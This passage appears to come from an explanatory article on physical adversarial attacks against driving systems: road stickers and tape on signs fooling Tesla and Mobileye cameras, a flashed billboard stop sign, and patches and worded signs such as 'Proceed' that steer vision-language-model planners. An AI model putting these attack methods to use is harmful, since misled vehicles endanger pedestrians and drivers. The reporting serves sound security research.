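In the same study, an existing adversarial T-shirt, meant to hide its wearer from a detector, worked without any redesign. It led to collisions with a pedestrian in about 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The comparison doesn't list a collision rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions may have happened because YOLO v2 detects pedestrians too late whatever they wear. Still, the finding that published attacks had no effect on the car applies to stop signs, not pedestrians.

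### Stickers on the road

Researchers had caused commercially sold cars to make errors before these studies. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on a road caused a Tesla to move into the oncoming lane while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering.

According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, researchers first found that Autopilot coped well with broken or covered lane markings, but three small stickers in the middle of the lane were enough to mislead it. This resembles the trade-off in sign recognition, since a system that easily fills in a damaged line is also more likely to accept a false one.

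Tesla called the result "not a real-world concern" because the driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to. South China Morning Post's *Tencent backed hackers who drew praise* reports both this statement and a friendlier one from the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, who wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual". InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla acknowledged the time, effort and skill involved but found the report ineligible for its reward programme for security flaws.

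In its reply, Tesla did not dispute that the stickers worked. The reply relies on an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to a car without one, and it may be inadequate even when the driver is paying attention. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface caused automated steering to leave its lane before a driver could react.

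Tencent Keen Security Lab also used a specially designed image to switch on the car's automatic wipers. Tesla objected that the researchers had shown the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a situation drivers would not meet on the road. In a third demonstration, the team broke into the car's computer and steered with a gamepad. Tesla answered that it had already fixed the main vulnerability in updates in 2017 and 2018. It didn't mention a fix in its replies about the wipers and the lane stickers.

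### Two inches of tape

In 2020, the security company McAfee published a simpler attack on a speed limit sign. Its researchers designed stickers to mislead their own webcam-based classifier, then tried them on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. The stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one by one to see when the attack would fail. It still worked with a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

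If the driver switched on cruise control by double-tapping a lever, the car took the misread 85 mph as its set speed and began to accelerate. McAfee reported that the tester braked well before the car reached 85, although MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* makes it sound as if the cars gained the full 50 mph.

McAfee told Tesla about the problem in September 2019 and Mobileye in October. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions dealt with such cases, and McAfee couldn't fool the camera in a 2020 vehicle, though it describes that test as very limited. CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding* quotes a Mobileye spokesperson as saying that altering a sign in this way can cause confusion.

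If the tape would also confuse people, the sign isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. A 3 with a longer middle bar looks a little more like an 8. McAfee writes that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. This shows that the tape was inconspicuous, but some of them might still have misread the "35" at a glance from a moving car.

McAfee's researchers moved to speed signs because, they wrote, cars at the time did not yet use stop signs to trigger braking. They also played down the danger, calling their work "highly academic at this time". Steve Povolny, who led the research group, said they were not trying to spread fear, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*. He also said that the affected model would reliably misread the sign. As in the four-car study, the attack worked dependably on one product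 but failed on another.

### A stop sign for an eighth of a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated an appearing attack on a commercially available car. They inserted a picture of a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Wang and colleagues assumed a rate of 20 frames per second in one of their calculations, and at that rate 125 milliseconds is two or three frames.

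This is roughly the result expected from the formula for appearing attacks when a system acts on a brief detection. However, the picture shows a stop sign, so the attack doesn't depend on a network's sensitivity to odd pixels. A classifier that resisted every few-pixel change would still recognise the sign. The system's mistake is to treat a flat image on an advertisement as a real sign. Nassi and colleagues report that the Mobileye 630, a separate driver-assistance device, also treated such brief images as real objects.

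### Newer driving systems

Recent research has moved on to systems in which one large network plans the car's route directly or describes the scene in words before choosing an action. Reported tests of these systems use simulators, recorded drives and small robotic vehicles, so the results apply more to designs that carmakers might adopt than to cars on sale.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three systems based on vision-language models, which take images and produce text. In a simulated town, they put a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter beside a crossing and a 2 by 1 m patch on a roadside billboard. The systems recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the patches. The unsafe advice typically lasted six to eight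 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds, so averaging over a few frames wouldn't have removed it.

These attacks alter far more than a few pixels. When the car must decide whether to stop for a pedestrian, the bus-shelter patch spans 5% to 7% of the width of a 1,920-pixel picture, or between 9,000 and 18,000 pixels in total if it appears roughly square. The attack is black-box, but Fernandez and colleagues estimate that it takes about 6,000 queries per patch. They also tested each candidate under five random changes of view, which would raise the total to 30,000 if each needed a separate query. They justify using only a simulator by citing evidence that such weaknesses reliably transfer to physical systems, but that claim is hard to reconcile with 28 failures in 30 on real cars.

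*Off the Rails* (2026) reports that, on one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planning systems tested. Across all the recorded drives, one system's driving score fell by at most 3.3%. The same system did badly under digital attacks, so the paper attributes the small effect to the difficulty of designing one patch for every scene. The paper's measure of success is also a poor guide to danger, because control patches with random textures had success rates of 45% and 55% against two of the systems but little effect on driving.

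In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays changing patches on his own vehicle to lead the victim to a different destination without breaking any traffic rules. This worked for 34 of 39 pairs of routes in a simulator. A sticker has to work on a single approach, but here one failed patch needn't end the attack, because the attacker keeps watching the victim's car and adjusts. The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car.

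In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) use signs with readable words instead of strange patterns. A vision-language model may treat the words as an instruction, so a "Proceed" sign can make a car move towards people on a crossing. The same word failed in one set of colours and worked in another, so the researchers used a search to choose both the words and the colours.

Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about the scene. On pictures the search hadn't used, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 81.9% of the time with the model GPT-4o, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With the smaller InternVL, the figures were 51.3% and 33.1%, so that system often chose the dangerous action even without an attack. The researchers think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.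 If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to this attack, which depends on the model reading the sign, whereas a few-pixel attack exploits changes that ought to carry no meaning.

Printed signs also worked at least 87% of the time on a small robotic vehicle. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* says the method is not necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet, but advises manufacturers to prepare for it as they adopt such models.
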